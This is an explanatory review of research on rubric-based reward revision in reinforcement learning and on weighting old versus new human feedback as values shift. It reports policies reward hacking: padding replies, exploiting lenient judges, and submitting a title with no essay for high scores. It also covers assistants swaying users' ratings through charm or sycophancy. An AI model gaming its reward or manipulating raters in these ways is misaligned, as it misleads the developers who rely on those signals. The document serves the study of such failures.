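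## Revising written grading criteria during training

A learned reward model gives each reply a score but no explanation, so developers have to work out its faults from the policy's behaviour. A rubric is easier to inspect and change. If the financial assistant starts inventing statistics, developers can add a criterion that penalises this and use it in the next training step. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics back to educational assessment and describes how they went from grading finished models to supplying the reward in training. In several recent methods, a language model revises the criteria while the policy trains.

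### How criteria become a reward

The judge model marks each criterion in a rubric as met (1) or unmet (0). Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, compute the reward as

reward = Σ wₖgₖ / (sum of the positive weights),

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and gₖ is the judge's mark. Criteria with negative weights penalise unwanted content.

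Suppose a user has a loan at 6% interest and a savings account that pays 4%, and asks what to do with a small inheritance. The assistant writes two replies:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the loan rate with the savings rate | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions keeping some money for emergencies | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions early-repayment charges | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Promotes a particular company's product | −4 | 0 | 0 |
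| Reward | | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Reply A compares the two rates but wrongly concludes that the user will gain more by saving. Reply B correctly recommends repaying the loan but omits the charges. Reply A meets every criterion and gets the higher reward, because no criterion tests whether the conclusion is correct. Adding a criterion for the correct conclusion, with a weight of 5, would give A 10/15 (0.67) and B 13/15 (0.87).

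Most of the experiments below use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples several replies to the same prompt and makes a reply more probable if its reward is above the group's average. With the original rubric and only these two replies in the group, GRPO would have trained the assistant to give the wrong advice.

### Judge errors and missing criteria

The fault in this example was in the rubric, which the judge applied correctly. In other cases the rubric is fine, but the judge credits something the reply doesn't contain. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

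The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models not used in training graded the same replies against the same criteria. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three stronger models rejected.

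With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended.

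On the untrained model's replies, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of medical criteria. That figure counts all criteria rather than newly credited ones, so the two measures aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that training pushes a model toward replies its judge misgrades, as it did with Hong and colleagues' frozen reward model. *EvoRS* (2026) recommends checking a reward on replies produced during training, not only on a fixed test set.

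Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups. In 36% of cases, the reply met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, the judge inferred something the reply had left out. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements might therefore help regardless of which judge developers use.

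In medicine, training with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, still produced a policy that did better on the rubric but worse on overall quality. When the stronger models compared replies using the rubric, they rated this policy above the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they rated the untrained model higher on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

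The rubrics' weights offer a plausible explanation. Criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for being correct or leaving something out carried 8.6%. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Over training, the share of inclusion criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share of correctness and omission criteria it met fell slightly. Its replies also grew longer and contained more false claims.

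This evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain with different weights to see whether the problem went away, and they ran each configuration once. Still, a policy can clearly do better on a correctly applied rubric while the same judges think it is getting worse, and fixing that requires changing the criteria.

### Evolving criteria in DR Tulu

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, change the criteria at every training step. DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter research agent that searches for sources and writes long answers with citations. Its training method, Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics, works as follows:

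1. Before training, the system searches the web for each question, and a language model, GPT-4.1, uses the results to write a first set of criteria. These *persistent* criteria stay in force throughout training.
2. At each step, the policy researches the question several times and writes an answer each time.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the answers, the search results behind them and the existing criteria, and proposes new criteria. *Positive* ones reward strengths or relevant facts that the existing criteria miss. *Negative* ones penalise bad habits, such as copying source text word for word to improve the citation score.
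4. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and the weighted formula turns these marks into a reward.
5. The system removes any added criterion on which all the answers got the same mark. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their marks and keeps a fixed number from the top.

Suppose two of four answers mention a recent clinical trial, so the marks on that criterion are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Only one answer copies, so the marks on a negative criterion for copying are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.43. If all four answers cite a source, the criterion for citing one has a standard deviation of zero and the system drops it. If there is room for only one more criterion, the system keeps the one about the trial because it has the higher standard deviation.

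The ranking makes sense for GRPO, which learns only from differences within a group, but it ignores importance. If one answer out of sixteen has a serious fault, scores on the criterion that detects it have a standard deviation of 0.24, so that criterion can lose its place to one that detects a trivial difference splitting the group evenly. The fault would also be easiest to stop while it is still rare. If every answer eventually has it, the criterion no longer separates them and the system removes it. GPT-4.1 can propose the criterion again later, but in the meantime the persistent criteria may be the only protection.

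### How much of DR Tulu's gain came from revision

DR Tulu averaged 53.9 across four benchmarks when it had only learned to imitate research by GPT-5, and 65.6 after reinforcement learning. Not all of the gain can be attributed to revising the criteria, because the reinforcement-learning run was long and also included persistent criteria and separate rewards for format, searching and citations.

Shao and colleagues tested revision more directly by training with the persistent criteria alone. This lowered average performance by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. Two points is about a sixth of the 11.7-point rise, so most of the improvement seems to have come from something other than revision. The comparison is rough because this test used three of the four benchmarks and a different run.

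Part of it came from how GPT-4.1 wrote the first criteria. In another test, Shao and colleagues trained an earlier version of the model for 500 steps with fixed rubrics. Its average score across four benchmarks rose from 54.7 to 56.7 with criteria based on a web search, to 55.6 with criteria written without one, and to only 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions. In all three cases, the whole gain came from one benchmark of scientific literature questions, and the average of the other three fell.

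The method doesn't seem to need a stronger model to write the criteria. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, both wrote the criteria and judged the answers, the average score reached 58.3 after 1,000 steps, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models. Training with random rewards did worse than training with rubrics, so the gains didn't come only from further training.

These results measure performance rather than reward hacking. The benchmarks also grade answers with rubrics, so a policy that has learned to cover every expected point could score well even if its answers had become bloated or less accurate. A comparison without a rubric, like the one by Mahmoud and colleagues, would help show whether this had happened.

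### Three other ways to revise

Other methods can revise the criteria more slowly than DR Tulu does, and can give the reviser more or less freedom. Rezaei and colleagues call their method OnlineRubrics. *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces Meta Policy Optimization (MPO), in which one language model rewrites the instructions of another that acts as the judge. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) alternates between training the policy and revising the rubric.

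| Method | When it revises | Who revises | What protects the original intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | Every training step | GPT-4.1, from a group of current answers | The persistent criteria |
| OnlineRubrics | Every training step | o3-mini, from eight pairs of replies | The human-written criteria, which the method never removes |
| MPO | Every 10 to 30 batches | A model with 32 or 72 billion parameters, from recent replies and their scores | The task description and any reference answers, but no fixed criteria |
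| MetaRubric | At the end of each training stage | A language model, one criterion description at a time | The initial rubric, a test on held-out replies and a separate review |

OnlineRubrics has o3-mini compare a reply from the current policy with one from an earlier policy and turn differences that the existing criteria miss into new criteria. It does this for eight pairs and removes duplicates, which leaves about eight additions. These apply to a single update, and the next update starts again from the human-written list. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, where the only criterion awards points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One reply usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds an unnecessary remark about solubility in acid, but both get full marks.

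A short proof supports the idea by bounding the gap between the training update that developers get and the one a complete rubric would give. The gap is at most the total weight of the missing criteria multiplied by a measure of the policy's sensitivity. In the loan example, the missing weight is 5, and adding the criterion about the conclusion reduces it to zero. But the proof assumes that the existing criteria are correct and correctly weighted, and adding a criterion that doesn't belong in the complete rubric can make the update worse.

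When used to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, OnlineRubrics raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 46.4% with human-written criteria alone to 55.0%. After correction for length, the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so much of the raw gain may reflect longer replies. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 36.2% to 38.1%.

In MPO, Kim and colleagues have the revising model look for errors in the judge's scores, propose refinements to the judge's instructions for each of several sampled replies, and merge them into one new set. Their clearest result comes from essay writing, where a policy trained against a 72-billion-parameter judge with fixed instructions written by experts learned to submit a title with no essay, and often received 4 or 5 points out of 5. Two repeats with the same random seed failed too. In ratings based on head-to-head comparisons by GPT-4o,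 the policy trained with fixed instructions scored 706, the untrained model 889, and the policy trained with MPO 1,244.

MPO didn't prevent reward hacking. Its policies also sometimes submitted only a title, wrote very short essays or answered in Chinese, and later revisions corrected this. But MPO saved a great deal of work. Researchers in an earlier project had refined a judge's instructions by hand over more than 60 training runs, and MPO beat the result by 1,064 to 1,003 in a single run. Its advantage was smaller in maths, where its accuracy was 50.4%, compared with 49.3% for fixed instructions that GPT-4o had refined in advance.

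**MetaRubric.** Fan and Yoon start from a judge error they call *vacuous credit*, in which a judge credits a criterion even though the reply lacks the required content. In one example, a heart patient asks how often to have check-ups, and a criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ by region, but the judge still credits it. They then took 1,000 replies that a judge had credited and deleted the content that had earned the credit. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of them, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%.

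MetaRubric therefore asks the judge for three scores between 0 and 1: whether the reply satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion's score is the lowest of the three. If the judge gives 1 for satisfaction, 0 for content and 0.8 for support, the reply scores 0 on that criterion.

After each training stage, MetaRubric raises the weights of groups of criteria that the policy fails more often than average. It limits these changes so that a desirable feature can't outrank an essential one. A language model also proposes clearer wording, such as replacing "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location".

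MetaRubric scored 6 to 20 points higher than standard GRPO on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, but only 0.2 to 1.8 points higher than the best of three newer training algorithms. On HealthBench-Hard with Qwen3-4B, freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered the score from 13.02 to 9.85, slightly below standard GRPO's 10.56. MetaRubric's other features therefore did not help in that test unless the rubric could change.

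Fan and Yoon also trained a new policy with the final rubric fixed from the start. It scored 9.04, recovering only 5% of MetaRubric's gain over the untrained model. On a benchmark of dental X-rays, it recovered 20.7%. They suggest that the sequence of revisions matters because each version addresses the mistakes the policy is making at the time. If so, the last version isn't necessarily the best to reuse in a new run. They used one random seed per configuration, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

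### Keeping the original intent

Keeping the original criteria doesn't guarantee that they keep their influence. Suppose the human-written criteria for a prompt have a total weight of 10, and the reviser adds others with a total weight of 20. The original criteria then control only a third of the reward. Developers could prevent this by capping the total weight of the additions.

MPO has no fixed criteria, so a requirement can disappear during a rewrite. If each rewrite had a 1% chance of permanently losing a particular requirement, there would be a 33% chance of losing it over the 40 rewrites in the essay experiment. MetaRubric has the strictest protection of the four methods. It accepts new wording only if it improves agreement with a panel of reference judges on held-out replies and a separate review finds that it preserves the original requirement.

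*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* describes a system that uses no human annotation, outside reward model or stronger teacher. It rewards a rubric writer when its criteria lead a small frozen judge to rank a pair of replies correctly. The pairs come entirely from the policy's own output. This makes training cheap, but if a pair labels the worse reply as better, the system has no outside standard to reveal the error.

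Even with an outside standard, the policy can influence revisions that draw on its replies, which makes the process riggable by Armstrong and colleagues' test. Rezaei and colleagues instruct o3-mini to base every new criterion on one of the two replies and not to add any from its own knowledge. This keeps the criteria relevant, but the policy's behaviour limits what they can cover. If the financial assistant quotes impressive statistics, the reviser might add a criterion that rewards "specific supporting figures" without checking whether they are real.

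A strict anchor also causes problems when the target norm changes. If the assistant now had to state the risks before reassuring anxious users, MetaRubric's review would correctly reject that change as inconsistent with the initial rubric, because the review is meant to clarify requirements rather than replace them. All four methods mainly correct faulty expressions of an unchanged norm. When the norm itself changes, someone with the authority to change it has to rewrite the persistent criteria or the initial rubric, and should record that revision separately from the automatic corrections.

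### Attacking the rubric before training

The methods described so far find weaknesses in the rubric only after the policy reveals them. RubricArmor, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rubric Armor*, looks for weaknesses before training begins. In one of their examples, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only the name of the city, so a reply that names Paris but places it in Asia passes.

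RubricArmor starts with a rubric that a language model wrote from the question alone. An attacker model then writes a reply that should pass every criterion despite a specific defect. The attack succeeds if the usual judge gives the reply full marks and a separate quality judge confirms that the defect is real and serious. A repair model revises the rubric, and RubricArmor accepts the revision only if the bad reply now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer confirms that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. RubricArmor repeats this process for up to seven rounds, stopping early if several consecutive rounds produce no accepted revision.

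RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better of two replies the higher score 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets in which the better reply was known. The best competing method reached 74.0%, and the unrevised rubrics reached 70.1%. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

Having the attacker write a deliberately flawed reply was important. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote a reply that satisfied the rubric but had no deliberate defect. The gains levelled off after the first few rounds, as fewer attacks succeeded.

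Yang and colleagues then used the rubrics to train three policies, and RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 24.3% with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, against 22.8% for the best competitor, and 42.4% with Qwen3-4B, against 42.2%. RubricArmor led on every measure that corrected for length or style, which suggests less padding, but the researchers did not track reward hacking during training.

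Beigi and colleagues' Hacker served a similar purpose for a learned reward model. An attacker that writes a few replies per question may still miss exploits that a policy finds over thousands of updates. RubricArmor also needs many model calls for each rubric, and a mistaken quality judge can introduce a bad criterion. Developers run this process once before training, but would have to repeat it for any rubric they rewrote to reflect a new norm.

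### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rubric's text unchanged but randomly ignores some of its criteria at each training step. Within a step, all replies to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares their scores with one another. Ignoring 30 to 50% of the criteria worked best.

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and a padded reply exploits one of them. Normally the exploit adds 0.1 to the reward. If training randomly drops half the criteria, the exploit adds 0.2 when its criterion is in use and nothing otherwise, so the average is still 0.1. Dropout therefore keeps the incentive but makes the reward for relying on a single criterion erratic, while a reply that is better on many criteria keeps a steadier advantage. The researchers offer this as an intuition rather than an established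 mechanism.

Randomly ignoring criteria during training is less effective when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria all reward a tidy structure, and training ignores each independently with a probability of 50%, it ignores all three only 12.5% of the time. *Block Dropout* groups similar criteria and ignores them together, which raises this to 50%.

The team trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the replies every 20 steps. Without dropout, Sonnet's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. Between steps 400 and 600, dropout raised Sonnet's average score by up to 3 points on the medical benchmark and 7 points on the science one. Dropout required no extra judge calls and had little effect on the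 reward from the full rubric.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the science benchmark fell 21.5 points from its peak, compared with 16.4 to 18.0 points with dropout. The peak without dropout was 67.5%, about 10 points above the best late-training average with dropout. A developer who can have a stronger judge check the model occasionally would do better to stop near the peak, and could use dropout to limit the loss from stopping late.

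Another option is to have a program check some criteria instead of the judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model extracts a value from the reply without seeing the correct answer, and a program then compares the value with that answer. The method also divides criteria into essential and additional ones, and a reply that fails an essential criterion gets no reward. If a correct recommendation were essential in the loan example, the wrong reply would get no reward, even though it mentions emergencies and charges. On 15 benchmarks involving images, the method raised average scores by 0.8 to 1.7 points over training that checked only the final answer. It suits loan calculations better than questions about how gently to deliver bad news.

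### Choosing how often to revise

How often to revise the rubric depends on how quickly the policy finds a new exploit. Suppose the policy takes 300 steps to find one after each revision, and each revision completely removes the current exploit. With a revision every 1,000 steps, the policy exploits the rubric for the last 700 steps of each interval, or 70% of training. With a revision every 400 steps, it does so for the last 100, or 25%. The share is 1 − 300/T for any interval T longer than 300 steps.

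If the policy needs another 100 steps after each revision to unlearn the old habit, the advantage of frequent revision shrinks:

| Steps between revisions | Exploited share if the habit stops at once | Exploited share if it lasts 100 more steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70% | 80% |
| 400 | 25% | 50% |
| 300 | 0% | 33% |

Making the rubric harder to exploit can substitute for frequent revision. Suppose an attack-and-repair process before training doubled the time the model takes to find an exploit, from 300 steps to 600. If the rubric were then revised every 1,000 steps, the model would exploit it for 40% of training, assuming each revision stopped the exploitation at once. Without the attack-and-repair process, the rubric would have to be revised every 500 steps to achieve the same percentage.

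In real policies, honest learning and exploitation overlap. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 39% of newly credited criteria were already wrong at the first measurement. The step at which quality peaks is still a useful guide for scheduling revisions. Quality peaked at around step 200 in that run and at around steps 200 to 240 in the 8-billion-parameter Rubric Dropout runs, which used the same judge. With the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues saw no peak before training ended. A revision schedule that suits one judge could therefore be far too slow, or unnecessarily fast, for another.

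The most obvious drawback of frequent revision is the extra computation. If OnlineRubrics ran for 1,000 steps with 64 prompts per step, it would make 512,000 comparisons and produce roughly as many new criteria. The judge would then have to grade responses against these as well as the human-written criteria, which numbered about ten per prompt in Rezaei and colleagues' general dataset.

A team could read every change in 25 revisions of a shared rubric, but it could only check a sample of hundreds of thousands of added criteria. Automatic checks help, but they let through more bad changes as the number of proposals grows. If a useless rewrite has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement on held-out replies, 100 useless rewrites will produce about five false acceptances.

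Each revision also makes it harder to compare scores from before and after the change. Kim and colleagues found that the same essays scored lower under later versions of their instructions than under earlier ones, so a falling score might only mean stricter grading. The policy also has less time to learn from each version, and may spend part of that time unlearning what the previous version rewarded.

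There doesn't seem to be a controlled comparison of different revision intervals. Kim and colleagues found that most meaningful changes came in the first 5 to 10 of their 40 revisions, and suggest adjusting the schedule to the state of training. That would mean revising often at first and less often once new replies stop exposing faults in the criteria. Developers could also keep a stronger judge outside the training loop and revise whenever it rejects a growing share of newly credited criteria, regardless of the step count.

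## Weighing old feedback against new when values shift

Developers can quickly rewrite a rubric, but they can't ask thousands of past raters to reconsider. Suppose that in 100 rounds of comparisons, people preferred a financial assistant to reassure anxious users, and that people now want it to state the risks first. Pooling every round worked best in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, where the judge never changed. Here it would train the assistant on labels that were correct when raters gave them but now reflect an outdated norm. The new preference would need another 100 rounds to carry as much weight in the pooled data as the old one.

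### Discounting feedback by age

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a reply's score never changes. The dynamic Bradley–Terry model uses the same formula but lets each reply's score depend on the date. If the reassuring reply scored one point more than the risk-first reply last year, people chose reassurance 73% of the time. If the scores have since swapped, they now choose it 27% of the time. Fitted to equal-sized batches from before and after the swap, the ordinary model would treat the reversal as noise and score the two replies equally.

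Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, combined the dynamic model with DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons. Their method, *Non-Stationary DPO*, doesn't estimate people's preferences at every past date. It estimates only the current ones, and gives each comparison less weight the older it is. Training minimises

loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(h),

where T is the present, t is the date of the comparison and σ(h) is the Bradley–Terry probability for a score gap of h. As in ordinary DPO, a reply's implied score is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference model does, and h is the preferred reply's score minus the other's. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. Setting it to 1 gives ordinary DPO.

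With a discount of 0.95 per round, the latest comparisons have full weight, comparisons from 14 rounds earlier have about 49%, and comparisons from 100 rounds earlier have 0.6%. However long developers collect data, the weights add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 rounds' worth. The newest n rounds carry 1 − 0.95ⁿ of the total weight, which first exceeds half at n = 14. If 80% of people used to prefer reassurance and 20% do now, the assistant would start to favour the risk-first reply after 14 rounds instead of 100.

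Son and colleagues also prove an upper limit on *regret*, which is how much less reward the trained policy earns than the best policy for today's preferences. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit is d√B / n^(1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features that determine preferences, and B is the *variation budget*, a cap on how far preferences move in total. Quadrupling B doubles the limit. Halving the limit takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas standard methods need only four times as many when preferences stay fixed.

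The proof uses a discount of 1 − √(B/(dT)), where B is the budget for the total distance preferences can move, d is the number of features, and T is the number of time steps. In one synthetic test with eight features and 100 time steps, preferences moved a total distance of about 3.1, which gives a discount of 0.94. Developers would rarely know B in advance. The budget also limits how much preferences change but not when they change. If everyone changed their minds the day before training, no comparison would reflect the change, so no discount could correct for it.

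### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues trained the language model Llama-2-7B on data to which they had added drift over 100 time steps. In one test, answers to survey questions moved gradually from those typical of the United States to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil. With a discount of 0.95, the model identified the currently preferred answer more than 60% of the time, compared with around 55% for methods that ignored dates. Adding the date to the prompt made little difference.

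The gap between Non-Stationary DPO and ordinary DPO reached 20 percentage points when preferences switched abruptly and late, because a model that weights all comparisons equally then learns mostly the old preferences. If the switch comes at step 81 of 100, only 20% of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, but a discount of 0.95 per step raises their share of the weight to 65%. When preferences didn't change, Non-Stationary DPO did as well as ordinary DPO.

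These results show that discounting older feedback works when newer labels are more accurate, and the researchers designed the tests so that they were. In the tests that switched from rewarding helpfulness to safety, they even calculated the discount from the date of the switch. None of the tests involved real people changing their minds.

### When age is a poor guide

*Moral Change or Noise?* reports a study in which 404 participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. When the same pair came up again, participants changed their answer 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Preference models had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. For the least stable group, errors also increased with time since training in three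 of four tests.

These changes may justify discounting older answers, depending on why they happened. Some participants relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics in later sessions. If they had worked out what mattered to them, their later answers are better evidence, but if they were tired, their earlier answers are better. Their choices alone can't show which explanation is right. If the participants' values hadn't changed, discounting would only throw away information. Over 100 rounds, a discount factor of 0.95 per round makes random error about 60% larger than equal weighting does.

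A single discount also treats all old feedback alike. The financial assistant's old comparisons about calculating loan interest are still correct, but they lose weight as quickly as those about reassurance. *PEARL* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which only some users' preferences change, by using prediction errors to forget selectively. In one test, 75% of users gradually reversed their preferences over three training periods and then stopped changing. Average reward fell sharply during the change for every method, including *PEARL*. The paper doesn't test endless drift, on the grounds that real preferences settle after a transition.

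Another approach avoids retraining. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a reward model that infers current preferences from a few examples in its input. Choices alone may not determine the reward, so the method also uses people's response times. The paper proves that adding response times is enough under its assumptions.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that people usually rate a reply before they have seen its consequences. A user who rates investment advice today may judge it differently in a year. That later verdict concerns an old reply, but it may be the best evidence developers have, so they should at least record both when the assistant gave the advice and when the user rated it.

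### Faster tracking makes the signal easier to steer

The discount depends on when people gave feedback, not why. If the assistant's own influence leads users to prefer brisk, confident replies, their new ratings gain weight just as fast as ratings that reflect a genuine change of values, and hold half the total weight after 14 rounds. Feedback from before the assistant's release is usually the least affected by its influence, but after 50 rounds each of those comparisons has only 8% of its original weight.

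Suppose a signal averages users' ratings of confident replies on a ten-point scale, with older ratings given less weight. The target norm rises by 0.02 points per round for good reasons. For five rounds, the assistant also charms users into adding 2 undeserved points to their ratings, until developers notice and stop it.

| Discount per round | Rounds until new feedback holds half the weight | Lag behind the genuine change, in points | Error after five rounds of influence, in points |
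|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.1 | 1.34 |

Lowering the discount γ makes tracking faster. This reduces the lag, which is the speed of the change divided by (1 − γ), but increases the error from influence, which is 2 × (1 − γ⁵). With these invented numbers, a discount near 0.95 is a reasonable compromise. A lower discount would be better if the norm moved faster, and a higher one if the assistant were more persuasive.

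A fast-tracking signal recovers sooner once the influence stops. With a discount of 0.80, the error falls from 1.34 points to 0.14 within ten rounds. If the influence never stops, the error in every row eventually reaches the full 2 points, and the discount only determines how soon.

There is a serious argument for tracking quickly anyway. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models people who each have a personal AI assistant. At every step, the assistant moves its estimate of the user's values a fraction λ of the way towards their current values. This is the same kind of average as above, with λ in place of 1 − γ. The assistant also pulls the user's values towards its estimate, with strength α, while experience pulls them towards values that suit current social conditions, with strength w.

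If conditions change at a steady speed v, the user eventually lags behind them by v(α + λ)/(λw). With the paper's default settings (v = 0.002, α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 0.08, twice what it would be without an assistant. Halving λ increases the lag to 0.12, and raising λ to 0.5 reduces it to 0.048. So an assistant that is slow to notice change can hold people to their old values, which is a form of the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues described.

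Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "trust trap". In their model, users stop relying on an assistant when its estimate differs from their own values, so they have no reason to leave if both have become outdated together. Sycophancy makes this worse by hiding the difference.

In the model, assistants can only pull people towards their own past values. The assistants gain nothing by making users easier to please, so faster tracking has no downside. Success is defined as how closely people's values match social conditions, so conforming to a bad society would count as success. The model is a good argument against very slow tracking, but it can't show that fast tracking is safe when the assistant earns reward from the people it influences.

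Developers can discount old feedback at different rates. If they know that the norm on reassurance changed in March, they can relabel or remove the affected comparisons immediately and keep the rest at full weight. If they can't explain a change, they could discount older feedback slowly and compare the ratings with those from a small group of people who don't use the assistant. If both groups have changed their views, the assistant is unlikely to be the main cause.

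### Retraining when people respond to the policy

Discounting old feedback treats drift as something that happens independently of the policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that repeatedly refitting a reward model can also create a feedback loop between the evaluator and the policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) studies this kind of loop by letting both the rewards and the environment's behavior depend on the deployed policy. After each deployment, the environment responds, and developers retrain the policy for the environment they now observe.

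A stable policy is already the best one for the environment it has produced, so retraining leaves it unchanged, as with the reward models that Wolf and colleagues call performatively stable. A *performatively optimal* policy earns the most reward once the environment has responded to it. Mandal and colleagues show with a two-action example that stable and optimal policies can differ.

Suppose the financial assistant warns users in a share θ of its replies and reassures them in the rest. As warnings become more common, users tire of them and value reassurance more, so a warning earns 0.5 − 0.2θ and reassurance earns 0.5 + 0.2θ. If a quarter of replies are warnings, warnings earn 0.45, reassurance earns 0.55, and the average is 0.525. Retraining therefore favors reassurance and removes the warnings. Both kinds of reply would then earn 0.5, so the reward gives no incentive to bring warnings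 back. The policy is now stable, but its average reward has fallen from 0.525 to 0.5.

Choosing the performatively optimal policy would fix this example, but it would be a poor general rule. In Bob's case, it would favour converting him to conspiracy theories, as real-time reward does. Both definitions treat people's responses as given, regardless of whether the policy should have caused them.

Repeated retraining doesn't always reach a stable policy either. Mandal and colleagues prove that it does if *regularisation* is strong enough relative to how sharply the environment responds. Regularisation here is a penalty that discourages the policy from concentrating on a few actions. The requirement is very conservative. For an environment with a single state, where rewards change by at most 1% as much as the policy's behaviour does and future rewards are discounted by 0.9 per step, the theorem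 requires a regularisation strength of 12 × 2 × 0.01 / 0.1⁴ = 2,400.

Much weaker regularisation was enough in their experiments. One agent repeatedly retrained to guide a figure across a grid, and other agents could redirect it. With a regularisation strength of 1, retraining settled on a stable policy when the other agents responded smoothly to the first agent's policy, but not when they responded sharply. Stronger regularisation made retraining settle faster. The first agent also reached a stable policy when it took a small step towards the best policy each round instead of retraining fully, but large steps made it diverge.

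If the financial assistant's policy never settles, users' values could appear to be changing. Suppose users who hear only reassurance start asking for warnings, and users who hear only warnings start asking for reassurance. An assistant that retrains fully on the latest ratings would switch back and forth every round. A dashboard would show preferences reversing repeatedly, even though the way users respond to the assistant never changes. Averaging over more rounds would dampen the swings, which is another advantage of slow tracking. But a policy can also settle because it hardly responds to feedback, so a steady dashboard isn't evidence that the ratings reflect what people should want from the assistant.

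### Nine centuries of values in text

Most preference datasets cover too short a period to show how values change over generations, so Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used historical writing in *ProgressGym*. They collected 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022 and fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3 on the text from each century, from the 13th to the 21st. These 18 models stand in for people of those times. To compare values, the researchers asked each model moral questions and summarised its answers as 19 numbers.

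ProgressGym has three tasks. In PG-Follow, an AI model has to match each century's values as they arrive. In PG-Predict, it sees the same sequence but scores better for matching the values of later centuries. In PG-Coevolve, the AI's answers also help train the simulated people, and the score depends on whether those people still develop as people did in later centuries.

The simple baselines included "lifelong" methods, which align the AI with the latest century's preferences each time, using DPO or RLHF, and "extrapolative" methods, which project past trends forward. For example, if a preference went from −1 to +1 between two centuries, a straight-line forecast gives +3, and training repeats that comparison three times.

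| Task | Maximum score | Best score | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG-Follow | 8 | 7.03 | Lifelong, with DPO |
| PG-Predict | 45 | 31.68 | Lifelong, with DPO |
| PG-Coevolve | 45 | 38.96 | Second-order extrapolation, with DPO |

On the prediction task, following the latest values beat every attempt to predict how values would change. In the coevolution task, extrapolation beat a lifelong method using RLHF by only 0.3 points. Some combinations broke the AI's ability to follow instructions, and one scored just 0.58 on PG-Follow. Qiu and colleagues used only the 8-billion-parameter models in these tests and call the results exploratory.

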